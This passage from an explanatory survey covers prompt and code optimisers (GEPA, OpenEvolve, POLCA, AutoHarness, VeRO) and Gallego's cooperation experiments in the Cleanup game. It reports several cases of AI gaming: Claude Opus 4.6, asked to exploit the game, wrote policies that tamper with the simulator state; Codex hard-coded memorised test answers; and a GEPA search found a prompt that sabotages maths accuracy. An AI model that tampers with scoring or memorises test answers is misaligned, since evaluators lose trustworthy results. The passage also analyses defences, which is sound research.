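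Stricter acceptance rules did not produce better instructions. One rule picked a winner on half the questions and required it to win again on the other half. Its result was 1.6 points lower than that of keeping the highest-scoring version, though the difference could be due to chance. Using a conventional significance test lost 7 and 12 points of improvement on one task, because a strict test rejects good edits along with lucky ones. *PACE* (2026) proposes a more flexible test that keeps comparing two versions until there is enough evidence to decide. This test limits the chance of accepting a useless edit in each decision, but not over a whole run.

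Hu and Tang suggest one reason the simple rule holds up so well, which they call *lock-in*. Once a version has won with a lucky score, later edits have to beat that inflated score, so the loop accepts fewer of them. AgentOptimizer's roll-back could have the same effect, because it compares each update with a score measured once. Lock-in keeps out harmful edits, but it can also keep out small improvements. Hu and Tang's experiments covered only written instructions, so the numbers may differ for code.

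### How GEPA and OpenEvolve choose

GEPA and OpenEvolve, the two main methods POLCA competes with, both keep many versions instead of one. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed GEPA for prompts, but it also works on code. *optimize_anything* (2026) applies GEPA to any kind of text. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a GEPA run on a coding agent's harness changed how the agent runs shell commands.

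Each round of GEPA has four steps:

1. Pick an earlier version as the parent.
2. Run it on a small batch of training tasks and have a language model write an improved child from the results.
3. Run the child on the same batch, and drop it if it doesn't beat the parent.
4. Test a surviving child on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the validation set.

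GEPA has an unusual way of choosing the parent, the version to edit next, called *Pareto selection*. Suppose there are seven validation tasks. Version A solves the first six, B solves the first five, and C solves only the seventh. GEPA excludes B because A does at least as well on every task, then picks A six times out of seven and C once. Always choosing the version with the best average would never pick C, which may contain an idea that A lacks. On four sets of tasks, Pareto selection improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best version and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

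Noise causes trouble at two points, the first of which is the comparison between parent and child. In the POLCA experiments on customer service described below, GEPA's training batches contained two tasks. If all tasks are equally hard, a child with a true success rate of 60% outscores a parent with a rate of 50% on two tasks only 39% of the time. A child that also has a 50% success rate outscores that parent 31% of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes better children from equal ones.

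The second is the validation score, which GEPA measures once and never updates, so a version that solves a difficult task by luck can keep being chosen as a specialist in it. Hu and Tang ran GEPA on three tasks with 16 validation questions. For classifying questions by topic, the reported gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. For sorting bank customers' queries, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. For school mathematics, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the prompt was actually 0.9 points worse. With 256 validation questions, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. Agrawal and colleagues evaluated their prompts on separate test sets, so this problem does not affect their published results.

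OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. It uses a method called *MAP-Elites*, which sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and structure and keeps the best-scoring program in each cell, so a long program doesn't have to beat a short one to be kept. OpenEvolve also runs several separate populations, called islands, and occasionally copies programs between them. The optimiser's prompt includes top-scoring programs and others chosen for being different.

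This works well when scores are exact. *OpenEvolve* (2025), the article that launched the software, describes fitting 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. The search moved from arranging the circles in rings to arranging them in a grid, then to a program that called a numerical optimiser. It reached a sum of 2.634, close to AlphaEvolve's 2.635. When scores are noisy, though, a program that gets a high score by luck can keep its cell even when better programs compete for it.

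### POLCA

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2026) built POLCA on Trace, which two of them had helped to create. OptoPrime still writes the edits, while POLCA selects which programs it works on and what other information it receives.

Its scores vary for three reasons. Each round samples only some of the tasks, the agent may act differently on the same task, and the evaluator may give different marks to the same result, especially if it is a language model. OptoPrime is also unpredictable and can write different edits from the same evidence. POLCA's aim is to find the program θ with the highest expected score

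μ(θ) = E[r],

where r is the evaluator's score and the average covers all three kinds of variation.

POLCA keeps its programs in a *priority queue*, a list ordered by each program's average score so far. The queue acts as an archive, like the one the Darwin Gödel Machine uses for versions of itself. Each round goes as follows:

1. Sample a small batch of tasks.
2. Take the programs with the highest averages, usually five, and run them on the batch. Add the new results to their averages.
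3. Have a separate language model, the *Summarizer*, compare successful and failed attempts from across the queue and write general advice.
4. Give OptoPrime each of the selected programs with its latest results and the advice, and ask for a new version of each.
5. Drop any new version that is too similar to a program already in the queue.
6. Run the remaining versions on the same batch and add them to the queue.

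When the budget runs out, POLCA returns the program with the highest average.

With the ten useless edits, the leader starts at about 67%, and its average falls to about 59% after 20 more attempts. The runner-up typically scored 61%, so it takes the lead and is then tested more. Lucky programs lose their lead this way without any explicit decision to reject them.

A program that is unlucky in its first attempts is less well protected. On the customer-service tasks, each new program started with two attempts. A program with a true success rate of 57.5% has an 18% chance of failing both, which would leave it with an average score of zero and little chance of being tested again. The published algorithm also sets no minimum number of attempts for the final winner, so a new program that succeeded on its only two tasks would beat one with 80 successes out of 100.

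The similarity test in step 5 uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. POLCA accepts a new version only if its embedding is more than a threshold distance ε from that of every program in the queue. This saves evaluations, because language models often propose the same idea in different words. POLCA learned worst with ε set to zero, which turns the filter off. Setting ε too high sped up the early rounds but lowered the final score.

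But a small change to a program's text can greatly change what the program does. In the Trace robot-arm experiment, the edit that finally made the arm carry the puck changed a single 0 to a 1. The embeddings of the programs before and after that edit would presumably be almost identical, so POLCA might have discarded the successful one without running it.

### The convergence guarantee

Ren and colleagues prove that a simplified POLCA spends less and less of its time on poor programs. This version selects one program at a time and orders the queue by the average score plus a bonus,

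average + 2σ√(log n / T),

where T is the number of times the program has been tested, n is the total number of rounds, and σ measures the noise in a single score. The bonus is larger for programs with few tests, so an unlucky newcomer gets another chance. The POLCA in the experiments has no such bonus, so the proof does not cover it.

The main assumption is that the optimiser never gets completely stuck. Let B be the highest possible score. From any program scoring B − γ or less, the optimiser must have a probability of at least δ of producing one that is better by more than γ. The filter must also limit the queue to some maximum number of programs, N. The expected number of times POLCA selects a program scoring below B − γ is then at most about

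(B / (2γδ) + 64σ²N / γ²) × log n.

The first term accounts for the search for better programs, and the second for distinguishing good programs from ones that scored well by luck. For a yes-or-no score with B = 1 and σ = 0.5, if γ = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and N = 50, the first term is 25 and the second is 80,000. Taken literally, the limit becomes smaller than the number of rounds only after about a million rounds, while the customer-service run had 100. The result describes the long run, so it can't explain POLCA's performance in experiments.

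The proof also tacitly assumes that a better program enters the queue once the optimiser writes it. But the filter could reject the program for resembling an existing one, and the stated assumptions do not rule this out.

A second theorem concerns lost progress and assumes exact scores. Suppose a program needs five improvements and each edit succeeds half the time. If the optimiser always continues from the best version, it needs 10 edits on average. If it continues from the latest version, then in the worst case every failure destroys all earlier progress, so it needs five successes in a row, which takes 62 edits on average. OptoPrime on its own continues from the latest version. AgentOptimizer's roll-back gives most of the benefit of continuing from the best version while remembering only one version.

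### Results against GEPA and OpenEvolve

The clearest test with noisy scores used τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers of an online shop. The optimisers could edit extra instructions in the agent's prompt and trained on ten tasks. The agent then attempted every task ten times with each final prompt.

| Prompt | 10 training tasks | 105 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 39.2% |
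| GEPA | 55.7% | 41.7% |
| OpenEvolve | 37.3% | 42.2% |
| POLCA | 57.5% | 42.5% |

On the held-out tasks, POLCA leads GEPA by 0.8 points and OpenEvolve by 0.3, differences too small to show which is better. The 13% improvement that Ren and colleagues highlight is relative to the original prompt and includes the ten training tasks. OpenEvolve's low training score looks like the winner's curse. OpenEvolve tested each prompt once on ten tasks, with a standard error of about 15 points, so it could easily have picked a prompt that scored well by luck.

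POLCA's lead was much larger on VeriBench, where the task is to translate Python programs into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. In one version, the score depended only on whether the translation compiled. With 50 attempts per program, POLCA produced a compiling translation for 95.2% of the programs, compared with 73.8% for OpenEvolve and 69.5% for GEPA.

A compiler returns the same result every time, so noise can't explain these gaps. A simple loop that always revised the latest version also reached 88.8%, well ahead of GEPA and OpenEvolve. The likely reason is that the score is zero until the whole program compiles. An edit that fixes three of four errors still scores zero, so GEPA's strict rule discards it as no improvement and loses the progress. The simple loop keeps the partial repair, and so does POLCA if the new version is different enough.

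The remaining comparisons are less informative. POLCA came first on a set of 100 general-knowledge questions, but the prompts were tested on the same questions used for training. On KernelBench, which tests writing fast code for graphics processors, there was only one run. POLCA did better for a given number of rounds, but it runs many tests in parallel during each round. For a given total number of tests, it did not consistently beat GEPA.

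POLCA is also expensive. One τ-bench run used 31 million tokens on top of those used by the agent itself.

### Errors that re-testing leaves in place

Testing programs repeatedly reduces the effect of luck, and keeping earlier versions prevents a bad edit from wiping out a good program, but neither prevents overfitting. POLCA's 23-point gain on its ten training tasks held up over 100 new attempts at those tasks, so it wasn't luck. But the gain on the other 105 tasks was only 3 points. Detecting this would have required attempts at different tasks, though a few might have been enough.

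These methods also cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. POLCA looks for the highest expected score from the evaluator, regardless of what that score measures. Averaging helps when a language model gives the same answer a different score each time, but it does not remove a consistent bias, such as one towards longer answers.

The dust-tipping robot from the first section would pass every re-test. Better selection makes such a program more likely to be chosen, because a program that does the intended task can no longer score higher by luck.

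When a score rewards wrong programs, the only remedy is a better score. On VeriBench, a Lean program that compiles but behaves differently from the Python original gets full marks if the score measures only compilation. A second version of the test gave 30% of the score for compiling, 30% for passing unit tests, and 40% for a language model's comparison with a correct translation. The same wrong program would get 30% on this version if it failed the unit tests.

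Agrawal and colleagues showed that selection can also be effective at finding harmful prompts. They reversed GEPA's score so that it searched for instructions that made a model worse at competition mathematics but still described the task correctly. GEPA found a prompt that mixed the formatting rules with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. On 30 new problems with five attempts each, the prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

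## Cleanup and Gathering: cooperation programs and policies that alter the game

In Cleanup, a computer game for ten agents, apples grow only while the river is fairly clean. An agent loses a point by cleaning and gains one by collecting an apple, so each agent does best by collecting apples and leaving the cleaning to the others. If they all do that, the apples stop growing. Researchers call games of this kind *sequential social dilemmas*. *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Gallego, 2026) uses Cleanup and a simpler game, Gathering, to test whether language models can write programs that cooperate. In a separate test, Gallego asked a model to cheat, and it wrote programs that altered the game instead of playing it.

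### One program for ten agents

Both games take place on a grid and last 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river on one side, and apples grow in an orchard on the other. An agent can fire a cleaning beam or a penalty beam, losing 1 point each time. The penalty beam takes 50 points from any agent it hits and removes that agent for 25 steps. Gathering has no river, and its apples regrow on a 25-step timer. Two hits with a beam remove a rival for 25 steps, but an agent doesn't collect apples while it is fighting.

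The code policy is a Python function that takes the game's state and an agent's number and returns that agent's action. All ten agents run the same function, but they can take different roles because the code can assign tasks by number, for instance cleaning to agents 0 to 2.

1. A language model writes a first program. Its prompt contains the rules, a list of variables the program can read, some path-finding functions, and a working example that walks to the nearest apple.
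2. The validator scans the program's syntax for forbidden operations, such as `eval` and file access, and then runs it for 50 steps to catch crashes. If the program fails, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to three times.
3. Ten copies of the program play together on five random seeds.
4. The model receives its code and the results, and rewrites the program. Each run has three rewrites.

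In this loop, as in OptoPrime, the newest program replaces the previous one even if it scores worse.

### Efficiency and equality

Let Rᵢ be the total reward of agent i, N the number of agents and H the number of steps. *Efficiency* is the reward that the whole group earns per step:

U = (1/H) Σᵢ Rᵢ.

*Equality* depends on the differences between every pair of agents:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

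Suppose three agents clean and finish on −100 each, while the other seven collect apples and finish on 300 each. The total is 1,800, so U = 1.8. There are 21 pairs of a cleaner and a collector, each with a difference of 400. The double sum includes every pair twice, so it equals 16,800. Equality is therefore 1 − 16,800/36,000 ≈ 0.53. If all ten agents had finished on 180, equality would be 1.

The equality measure can take extreme values when the total reward is close to zero. If each cleaner scores −300 and each collector scores 150, the total is only 150 and equality falls to −5.3. Average equality is therefore hard to interpret for weak programs.

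Gallego used two further measures. *Sustainability* is the average time step at which agents earn reward, which is about 500 if the apples last the whole game and much lower if they run out early. *Peace* is the average number of agents in play.

### Reward alone, or reward with social measures

Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. With *sparse feedback*, the model sees its previous program and the average reward per agent. *Dense feedback* adds the four social measures and a short definition of each. In both conditions, Gallego prompted the model to maximise reward per agent.

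Of the four measures, efficiency (U) is redundant because the model already receives the average reward per agent, which is exactly 100U with ten agents and 1,000 steps. Any new information comes from equality, sustainability and peace.

The table shows average efficiency, with the lowest and highest values in brackets. There were three runs per condition.

| Game | Model | First program | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
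|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 (1.16–2.57) | 2.75 (1.44–3.49) |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 (1.04–1.32) | 1.37 (1.16–1.73) |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 (4.48–4.63) | 4.59 (4.50–4.65) |
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 (3.39–3.56) | 3.53 (1.60–4.58) |

In Cleanup, dense feedback raised average efficiency by 54% with Gemini and 20% with Sonnet. Equality rose too, from 0.13 to 0.54 with Gemini. In Gathering, where agents only have to stay out of each other's way, the two kinds of feedback produced nearly the same results.

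The ranges overlap in every row, and each condition had only three runs. Even if all three runs with dense feedback had beaten all three without it, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

A follow-up study from May 2026 gives another reason to doubt the size of the effect. Its baseline was the same pipeline, including the social measures, but it averaged 1.93 with Gemini and 0.86 with Sonnet, down from 2.75 and 1.37. The settings may have differed, for instance in how long the models could reason, but 1.93 is closer to what Gemini had achieved from reward alone than to 2.75.

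The published programs suggest how dense feedback could help. One program written with it matches the number of cleaners to the amount of waste, up to seven of the ten agents, and sends them where the beam will clear the most. A program written from reward alone only ever lets the same four agents clean, and each starts when the waste passes a fixed level. These are excerpts from the best versions of selected runs, so they may not be typical.

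Gallego also tried GEPA, which could edit only the prompt and received only the reward as feedback. With Gemini, it reached 0.77 in Cleanup. This is best compared with the 1.79 that Gemini reached by rewriting its own code, also from reward alone. In Gathering, GEPA reached 3.45, slightly below the 3.71 of Gemini's first, unoptimised programs.

### Feedback aliasing

The revised version of the paper, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, attributes the difference between the games to *feedback aliasing*, in which two faults produce the same score, so the score does not show which one to fix.

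An invented curve makes this concrete. Suppose that n of the ten agents clean, and the group's reward is

R(n) = n(10 − n).

Each of the 10 − n collectors harvests more when more agents clean, but every extra cleaner means one fewer collector. Five cleaners give the best score, 25. A program with three cleaners scores 3 × 7 = 21 and needs more of them, while one with seven scores 7 × 3 = 21 and needs fewer. A model that sees a score of 21 can read in its own code how many agents clean, but it has no evidence about whether that is too many or too few. If it changes the number by one in the wrong direction, it gets two or eight cleaners and a score of 16.

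Sustainability can distinguish the two cases. With three cleaners, the river gets dirty and the apples run out early, so sustainability is low. With seven, there are apples throughout the game but too few agents to pick them, so sustainability stays near 500.

A record of earlier attempts would also help, as OptoPrime's memory did with the traffic lights, because it would show whether adding the last cleaner had raised the score. Gallego's sparse feedback contained only the latest program and its score, so it was an unusually weak alternative to dense feedback.

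The definitions of equality and sustainability may also have steered the model towards shared work, whatever the values were. Gallego's comparison did not test this, because it had no condition that gave the model the definitions without the values.

### Policies that change the game

In the adversarial test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study the environment and write policies that exploit it. The model wrote five without further guidance. Some changed the agents' condition, and others changed the river or the apples directly. All five passed the syntax scan and the 50-step trial. They were tampering, as the first section defines it, because they raised the reward by means other than the actions they returned.

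One agent ran each of these policies while the other nine ran an ordinary program. When the others walked to the nearest apple, the attacker's reward rose as much as 59-fold, from 17 to 1,000, which is the most an agent can earn at one apple per step. When the others ran a better program that cleaned the river, an honest agent in the attacker's place already earned 104, so the strongest attacks raised the reward less than tenfold. The weakest did not raise it, because disabling the rivals also removed the cleaners.

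Someone reading only the social measures would have mistaken the attack for excellent teamwork. One policy raised efficiency in Cleanup to 5.99, compared with 3.49 in the best honest run. Its sustainability of 500.5 was also well above the best honest average of 433, though a few single runs matched it. The attacker earned 999 points, which leaves an average of about 555 for each of the others, twice Gemini's best average of 275 per agent. A loop that selects for efficiency would keep this policy.

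Gallego reports no such behaviour in the ordinary runs and leaves to future work whether the loop can produce tampering without an adversarial prompt. The ordinary prompts told the model to use only the listed variables and functions, and three rewrites gave it few chances to find an exploit. The models also differed, since Opus 4.6 wrote none of the ordinary programs.

### Why a read-only interface is the natural remedy

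The tampering worked because each policy received the live simulator object. Gallego's validator scanned for dangerous operations, but assigning a new value to a variable is ordinary Python, and the scan could not distinguish reading the game's state from writing to it.

A limited, read-only interface prevents a policy from altering the game. The simulator gives the policy a separate copy of the positions, walls, apples and waste, and accepts only an action in return. If the policy overwrites its copy, the real game stays the same. The interface could also limit what the copy contains, for example by leaving out the state of the random-number generator, which might reveal events that haven't happened yet.

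Gallego names two other standard defences. *State hashing* computes a fingerprint of the game's state before and after each call to the policy, so the scorer can reject any policy that changed the state during the call. *Process isolation* runs the policy in a separate process without access to the simulator's memory. Gallego tested none of these remedies.

Gallego sees a tension because the access that makes tampering possible also makes sophisticated cooperation possible. The tension looks smaller for the published strategies. One of the Gathering programs assigns each apple to the agent with the shortest walk to it, which requires reading the positions of agents, walls and apples but not changing them. Such a program should work just as well with a read-only copy of the game state, apart from needing a little more computing time.

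Even with a read-only interface, it is unclear what a policy may fairly read, as it was with FourRooms. Some Gathering programs in the follow-up read each apple's regrowth timer and wait where the next apple will appear. This seems fair, because an attentive player could work out the timing by counting steps.

### A coding agent edits the pipeline

The May 2026 follow-up added an outer loop in which Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, edited the pipeline that produces the policies. Claude could change the policy-writing model's prompt, the feedback, the library of helper functions, and settings such as the number of rewrites. After each edit, the pipeline ran and returned a score. The loop kept the edit only if the score was strictly higher than the best so far, and otherwise reverted it.

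Eight of the 12 runs were on Cleanup, and the other four were on a four-agent version of Gathering. Not counting the baseline runs, the coding agents tried 93 edits, kept 47 and discarded 46.

The validator and the scoring code stayed frozen, so a higher score had to come from the policies. This matters more when the optimiser is a coding agent with access to the files, because it could otherwise raise the score by changing one line of arithmetic in the scorer, or edit the validator to let forbidden programs through.

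Two gaps remained. First, the policies pass the environment object to the helper library, so a helper could change the game even when the policy that calls it looks harmless. A scan of the policy alone would miss this. Second, the follow-up researchers inspected only the final pipelines of the 12 runs for gaming. They found no fixed action sequences, interference with the random-number generator or leaks of hidden information, which is reassuring about the final versions but gives little evidence about the discarded ones.

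The second gap was that the coding agent could choose how many seeds to score on. In one run, the same pipeline gave the worst-off agent 295 points on one set of seeds and 100 on another. The coding agent responded sensibly by increasing the number of seeds from 5 to 8 and then 12, which made the score more reliable. But an agent with this freedom could also keep the seeds on which its work happens to score well. Changing the seeds also makes a new score no longer strictly comparable with the old best.

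The pipeline had no acceptance rule for its rewrites, and later rewrites often spoiled a good policy. Some of the coding agent's edits compensated for this. In one run, the agent added an instruction to copy the program almost unchanged, which the model sees once efficiency reaches 2.5. In another, the agent cut the number of rewrites from three to two.

### Efficiency and the worst-off agent

The objective of each run on Cleanup was either efficiency or the total reward of the worst-off agent, an objective inspired by the philosopher John Rawls. The results in the table are averages, taken over two runs each for the coding agent.

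| Pipeline | Objective | Gemini, efficiency | Gemini, worst-off agent | Sonnet, efficiency | Sonnet, worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 1.93 | −159 | 0.86 | −151 |
| GEPA | efficiency | 1.34 | −149 | 1.04 | −164 |
| GEPA | worst-off agent | 1.76 | 143 | −0.63 | −147 |
| Coding agent | efficiency | 3.20 | −211 | 3.12 | −196 |
| Coding agent | worst-off agent | 3.16 | 290 | 2.57 | 179 |

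When the objective was efficiency, the best policy made the same low-numbered agents clean whenever the river needed it. The group earned much more, but with both models the worst-off agent earned less than under the original pipeline. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, efficiency and the worst-off agent's reward are a hackable pair, since one rose while the other fell. The coding agent raised efficiency as asked, without cheating, but efficiency does not take into account which agents give up reward to clean.

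When the objective was the worst-off agent's reward, the policies shared the cleaning among the agents. In the best Gemini policy, three of the ten agents clean at any time and the roles rotate every 50 steps, so each agent cleans for 300 of the 1,000 steps. Optimising for the worst-off agent reduced the efficiency of Gemini's policies by about 1% and of Sonnet's by about 18%. One Sonnet run produced a policy without a rota, in which all the agents start cleaning when waste covers more than 22% of the river and return to collecting when it falls below 8%.

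Every run with the worst-off objective produced some such fairness mechanism, and no run with the efficiency objective did. The follow-up emphasises that the coding agent's instructions never mentioned taking turns, but they did define the objective and explain Rawls's idea. Sharing an unpleasant job is an obvious way to help whoever is worst off, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. For Gathering, the instructions suggested dividing the map into territories, and the policies did so.

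The coding agent also did most of the reasoning about fairness. In the Gemini run, the agent wrote the formula for the rota into the prompt, and Gemini used the formula almost unchanged.

With a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, optimising the pipeline for efficiency unexpectedly produced a lower efficiency (0.87) than optimising for the worst-off agent (1.71). The follow-up suggests that weaker models benefit from the structure that a fairness objective imposes, which is plausible but rests on one run for each objective.

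### Everyone cleans and nobody eats

GEPA's efficiency with Sonnet averaged −0.63, but its best run reached 1.60, with 6 points for the worst-off agent. If GEPA had two runs, as the coding agent did, the averages imply that the other had an efficiency of −2.86 and left its worst-off agent on −300. Agents in that run would have lost 286 points each on average, close to the worst-off agent's loss, so the losses must have been nearly even. This fits GEPA's highest equality score with Sonnet, a perfect 1.00. Probably all the agents cleaned and almost none ate.

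This was a failed optimisation rather than a reward hack, because the objective correctly gave the policy a terrible score, below the 0 that an agent would have earned by standing still all game. However, anyone who judged the policy by equality alone would have thought it ideal.

In the first Cleanup policies from Gemma's pipeline, the agents cleaned at every step and collected nothing. Each lost 1,000 points, the most an agent can lose by constant cleaning, so efficiency was −10 and equality was again 1.00. The equality was perfect because all the agents lost the same amount. A note in the follow-up attributes it to rewards near zero, which is true of Gemma's first Gathering policies but not of these.

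Under the worst-off objective, standing still beats the original pipeline by about 150 points, so a search could settle on policies that do nothing. The coding agent's runs scored higher than standing still, but one of GEPA's runs barely did.

### Do reused seeds still count as held-out?

The seeds used to score the coding agent form a validation set, because the score decides which edits to keep. The follow-up calls this score held-out, but it doesn't meet the definition in the first section. How far the score can differ from the agent's true performance depends on the number of seeds, the number of decisions, and how much information the optimiser gets from each decision.

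Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, work this out for an optimiser that learns only whether each version beat the best so far. The first version always counts as an improvement. If the optimiser submits T versions, the number of possible histories up to the j-th improvement is

N = (T − 1)! / [(j − 1)! (T − j)!].

Because the validation data influence the search only through this history, the search can end in at most N different programs. For scores between 0 and 1, the measured score of the j-th improvement then lies within

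ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

of the true score, except with probability δ, where n is the number of validation examples. With 50 versions, seven improvements and 5,000 examples, ε is about 0.047 when the total chance of error is 5%. With the follow-up's numbers, say 18 versions, five improvements and 12 seeds, ε is about 0.74, which guarantees almost nothing. The formula doesn't even apply there, because the coding agent saw the actual scores. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) derives a related bound for edits to coding agents and uses it to calculate how many held-out tasks a given accuracy requires.

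These are worst cases, and results in practice are often much better. Bertran and colleagues had Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, and yes-or-no feedback led to models at least as good as those from full scores. Overfitting became common only when they gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

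Small validation sets are more dangerous. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent tried 34 methods using data from six models. The validation error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The original Cleanup pipeline used five seeds, about as many as the six models here.

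Freezing the scorer does not prevent this. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) used a similar keep-if-better loop to build a program that identifies Quran verses in speech transcripts. The scorer was read-only, but in each of its three runs Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into the program, most of them memorised answers to particular test recordings. Claude Code wrote in none. The memorising stopped after the researchers added a separate test set, told the agents about it, removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from each other. They made all four changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

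Cleanup has no list of answers to memorise, and the gains there are too large to be mostly luck. The follow-up also averaged efficiency over all the policies each pipeline produced, including discarded ones, and the final pipelines still reached 2.5 to 3.0. Chance variation between seeds could easily explain smaller differences, such as Gemini's 3.20 under one objective and 3.16 under the other.

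A proper held-out test of 100 games on fresh seeds would have added about five minutes to a run of one to 13 hours, since simulating 5 to 12 games took 15 to 30 seconds.

As with the StarCraft programs, fresh seeds would still test only the same map with the same number of agents, and the best Gemini policy contains a rota written specifically for ten agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) illustrates how much a gain can shrink when conditions change. Coding agents improved a prediction program using flight data from 2006. Their programs beat the starting code by an average of 0.028 on unseen flights from the same year, but by only 0.009 on flights from 2007.

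## AutoHarness and VeRO: optimising the code around a language model

In a Kaggle chess contest between AI models, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. A program that checks each move before it is played could prevent such losses without changing the model. That program would be part of the harness, the code around the model. A harness usually leaves some or all decisions to a language model, unlike the Breakout and Cleanup programs, which chose every action themselves.

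This makes edits harder to judge. Each test requires running the model many times, which costs money, and the scores vary. A failure may come from the code or from the model. An optimiser that is free to edit everything could also raise the score just by switching to a stronger model.

### A move checker built from failed moves

Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had Gemini-2.5-Flash write its own harnesses for TextArena, a collection of games played through text. Each harness contains two Python functions. `propose_action` reads the board and suggests a move, and `is_legal_action` reads the board and a move and returns whether the rules allow it. The Google DeepMind team describes three ways to use them:

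- As an *action filter*, the code lists legal moves and the model ranks them.
- As an *action verifier*, the code checks the model's move. If the move fails, the model gets a warning and tries again.
- As a *policy*, the code chooses the move, and no model takes part in the game.

Most of the experiments use the verifier. The search for a good verifier keeps every version in a tree, with each rewrite branching from its original. *Thompson sampling* selects which version to rewrite next. It draws a random estimate of each version's promise, based on its score, and picks the version with the highest estimate, so strong versions get most of the rewrites and weak ones still get some.

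A version's score is the share of its moves that are legal. In each round, the code plays the moves it proposes in 10 parallel games for up to 1,000 steps, stopping at an illegal move or a crash. A critic then summarises at most five of the failed steps, and Flash rewrites the code. Flash rewrites both functions if the checker approved the illegal move, but only `propose_action` if the checker correctly refused it.

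Some TextArena games print the available moves, so Lou and colleagues removed these lists to stop the code from copying them. The search took an average of 14.5 rounds across the 32 games they chose for full evaluation, with chess taking 64. Every move was legal in new test runs of all 145 games, though many of these games are variants of each other, including 13 versions of the dice game Pig.

### Legal moves and good moves

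The perfect result covers only moves that the code itself proposed. When Flash chose the moves and the code checked them, the ​checkers let some illegal moves through in 7 of the 16 one-player games. Illegal moves made up 3.4% of moves in the fifteen puzzle and 2.8% in Rush Hour. Six of those seven checkers took five rounds or fewer to write, so the search probably stopped before they had been tested on the kinds of mistake Flash makes.

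A checker can also be too strict. Suppose a chess checker wrongly forbids castling and `propose_action` never castles. All the proposed moves are legal, so the score is 100%, but a model using the checker can never castle. Training would not reveal the fault, because the two rewriting rules respond only to moves that the game rejects.

The harness still raised Flash's average reward in the one-player games from 0.673 to 0.745, above the 0.707 of the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro. In two-player games, Flash with its harness won 56.3% of matches against Pro and lost 38.2%. But Pro played without a checker, and 17% of its moves in the one-player game PegJump were illegal. Lou and colleagues did not test Pro with a checker.

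Legality is a weak proxy for good play in some games. In the fifteen puzzle, sliding one tile back and forth is always legal but never solves the puzzle. GPT-5.2-High, OpenAI's model with extended reasoning, made only legal moves in this game, but its average reward was 0.183. The gap between legality and good play matters less for the verifier, because the model still chooses the moves, with the aim of winning. The gain was large where illegal moves had been the main problem. In PegJump, the share of legal moves rose from 68% to 98%, and the reward rose from 0.325 to 0.782.

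When the code plays alone, it needs a reason to play well. For the policy form, Lou and colleagues therefore changed the score to

H = 0 after an illegal move, and H = 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise,

where r is the game's reward, between 0 and 1. Any legal game now beats any illegal one. Averaging over games weakens this ordering. A program that wins half its games and breaks the rules in the other half averages 0.5, the same as one that always plays legally and earns nothing.

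The search for policies took 89.4 rounds on average and reached an average H of 0.939, which corresponds to a reward of 0.878 if every move was legal. The programs received a reward of 0.870 when tested, so they had hardly overfitted. One of them plays Minesweeper by using the numbers on the board to work out which squares must be safe, and guesses only when it has to.

GPT-5.2-High averaged 0.844 on the same 16 games. The code policies beat it in three games, lost in five and tied in eight. Their higher average comes entirely from the fifteen puzzle, where they scored 0.597. Without that game, both average 0.888. GPT-5.2-High also played each game only five times, so the two are best treated as equal.

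The difference in running costs is much clearer. The policies cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning cost about $640. These figures exclude the cost of the Flash calls that wrote the policies, which Lou and colleagues don't report. They tried policies only on one-player games, because playing well against an opponent usually requires looking ahead to the opponent's replies.

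### VeRO: limits that the optimiser cannot ignore

A move checker is a small part of a harness. With VeRO, a system that Scale AI introduced in February 2026, a coding agent can rewrite nearly all of it. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, distinguish the *target agent*, which does the task, from the optimiser, which edits the target agent's prompts, tools and control flow. The optimiser's problem is to

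maximise E[s(A)] over A in 𝒜ᵣ, subject to n ≤ B,

where s(A) is the score of target agent A on tasks held back from the search, 𝒜ᵣ is the set of programs the rules permit, n is the number of evaluations used, and B is the budget. The rules fix the model that the target agent calls, which rules out the trivial gain of upgrading it.

VeRO enforces this in software. Every change to a file creates a Git commit, a snapshot that the optimiser can inspect or restore. Only one tool can run evaluations, and it rejects requests once the budget runs out. After an evaluation, the optimiser can read the score, errors and full execution trace for each training task. File permissions block its access to the test data and the scoring code.

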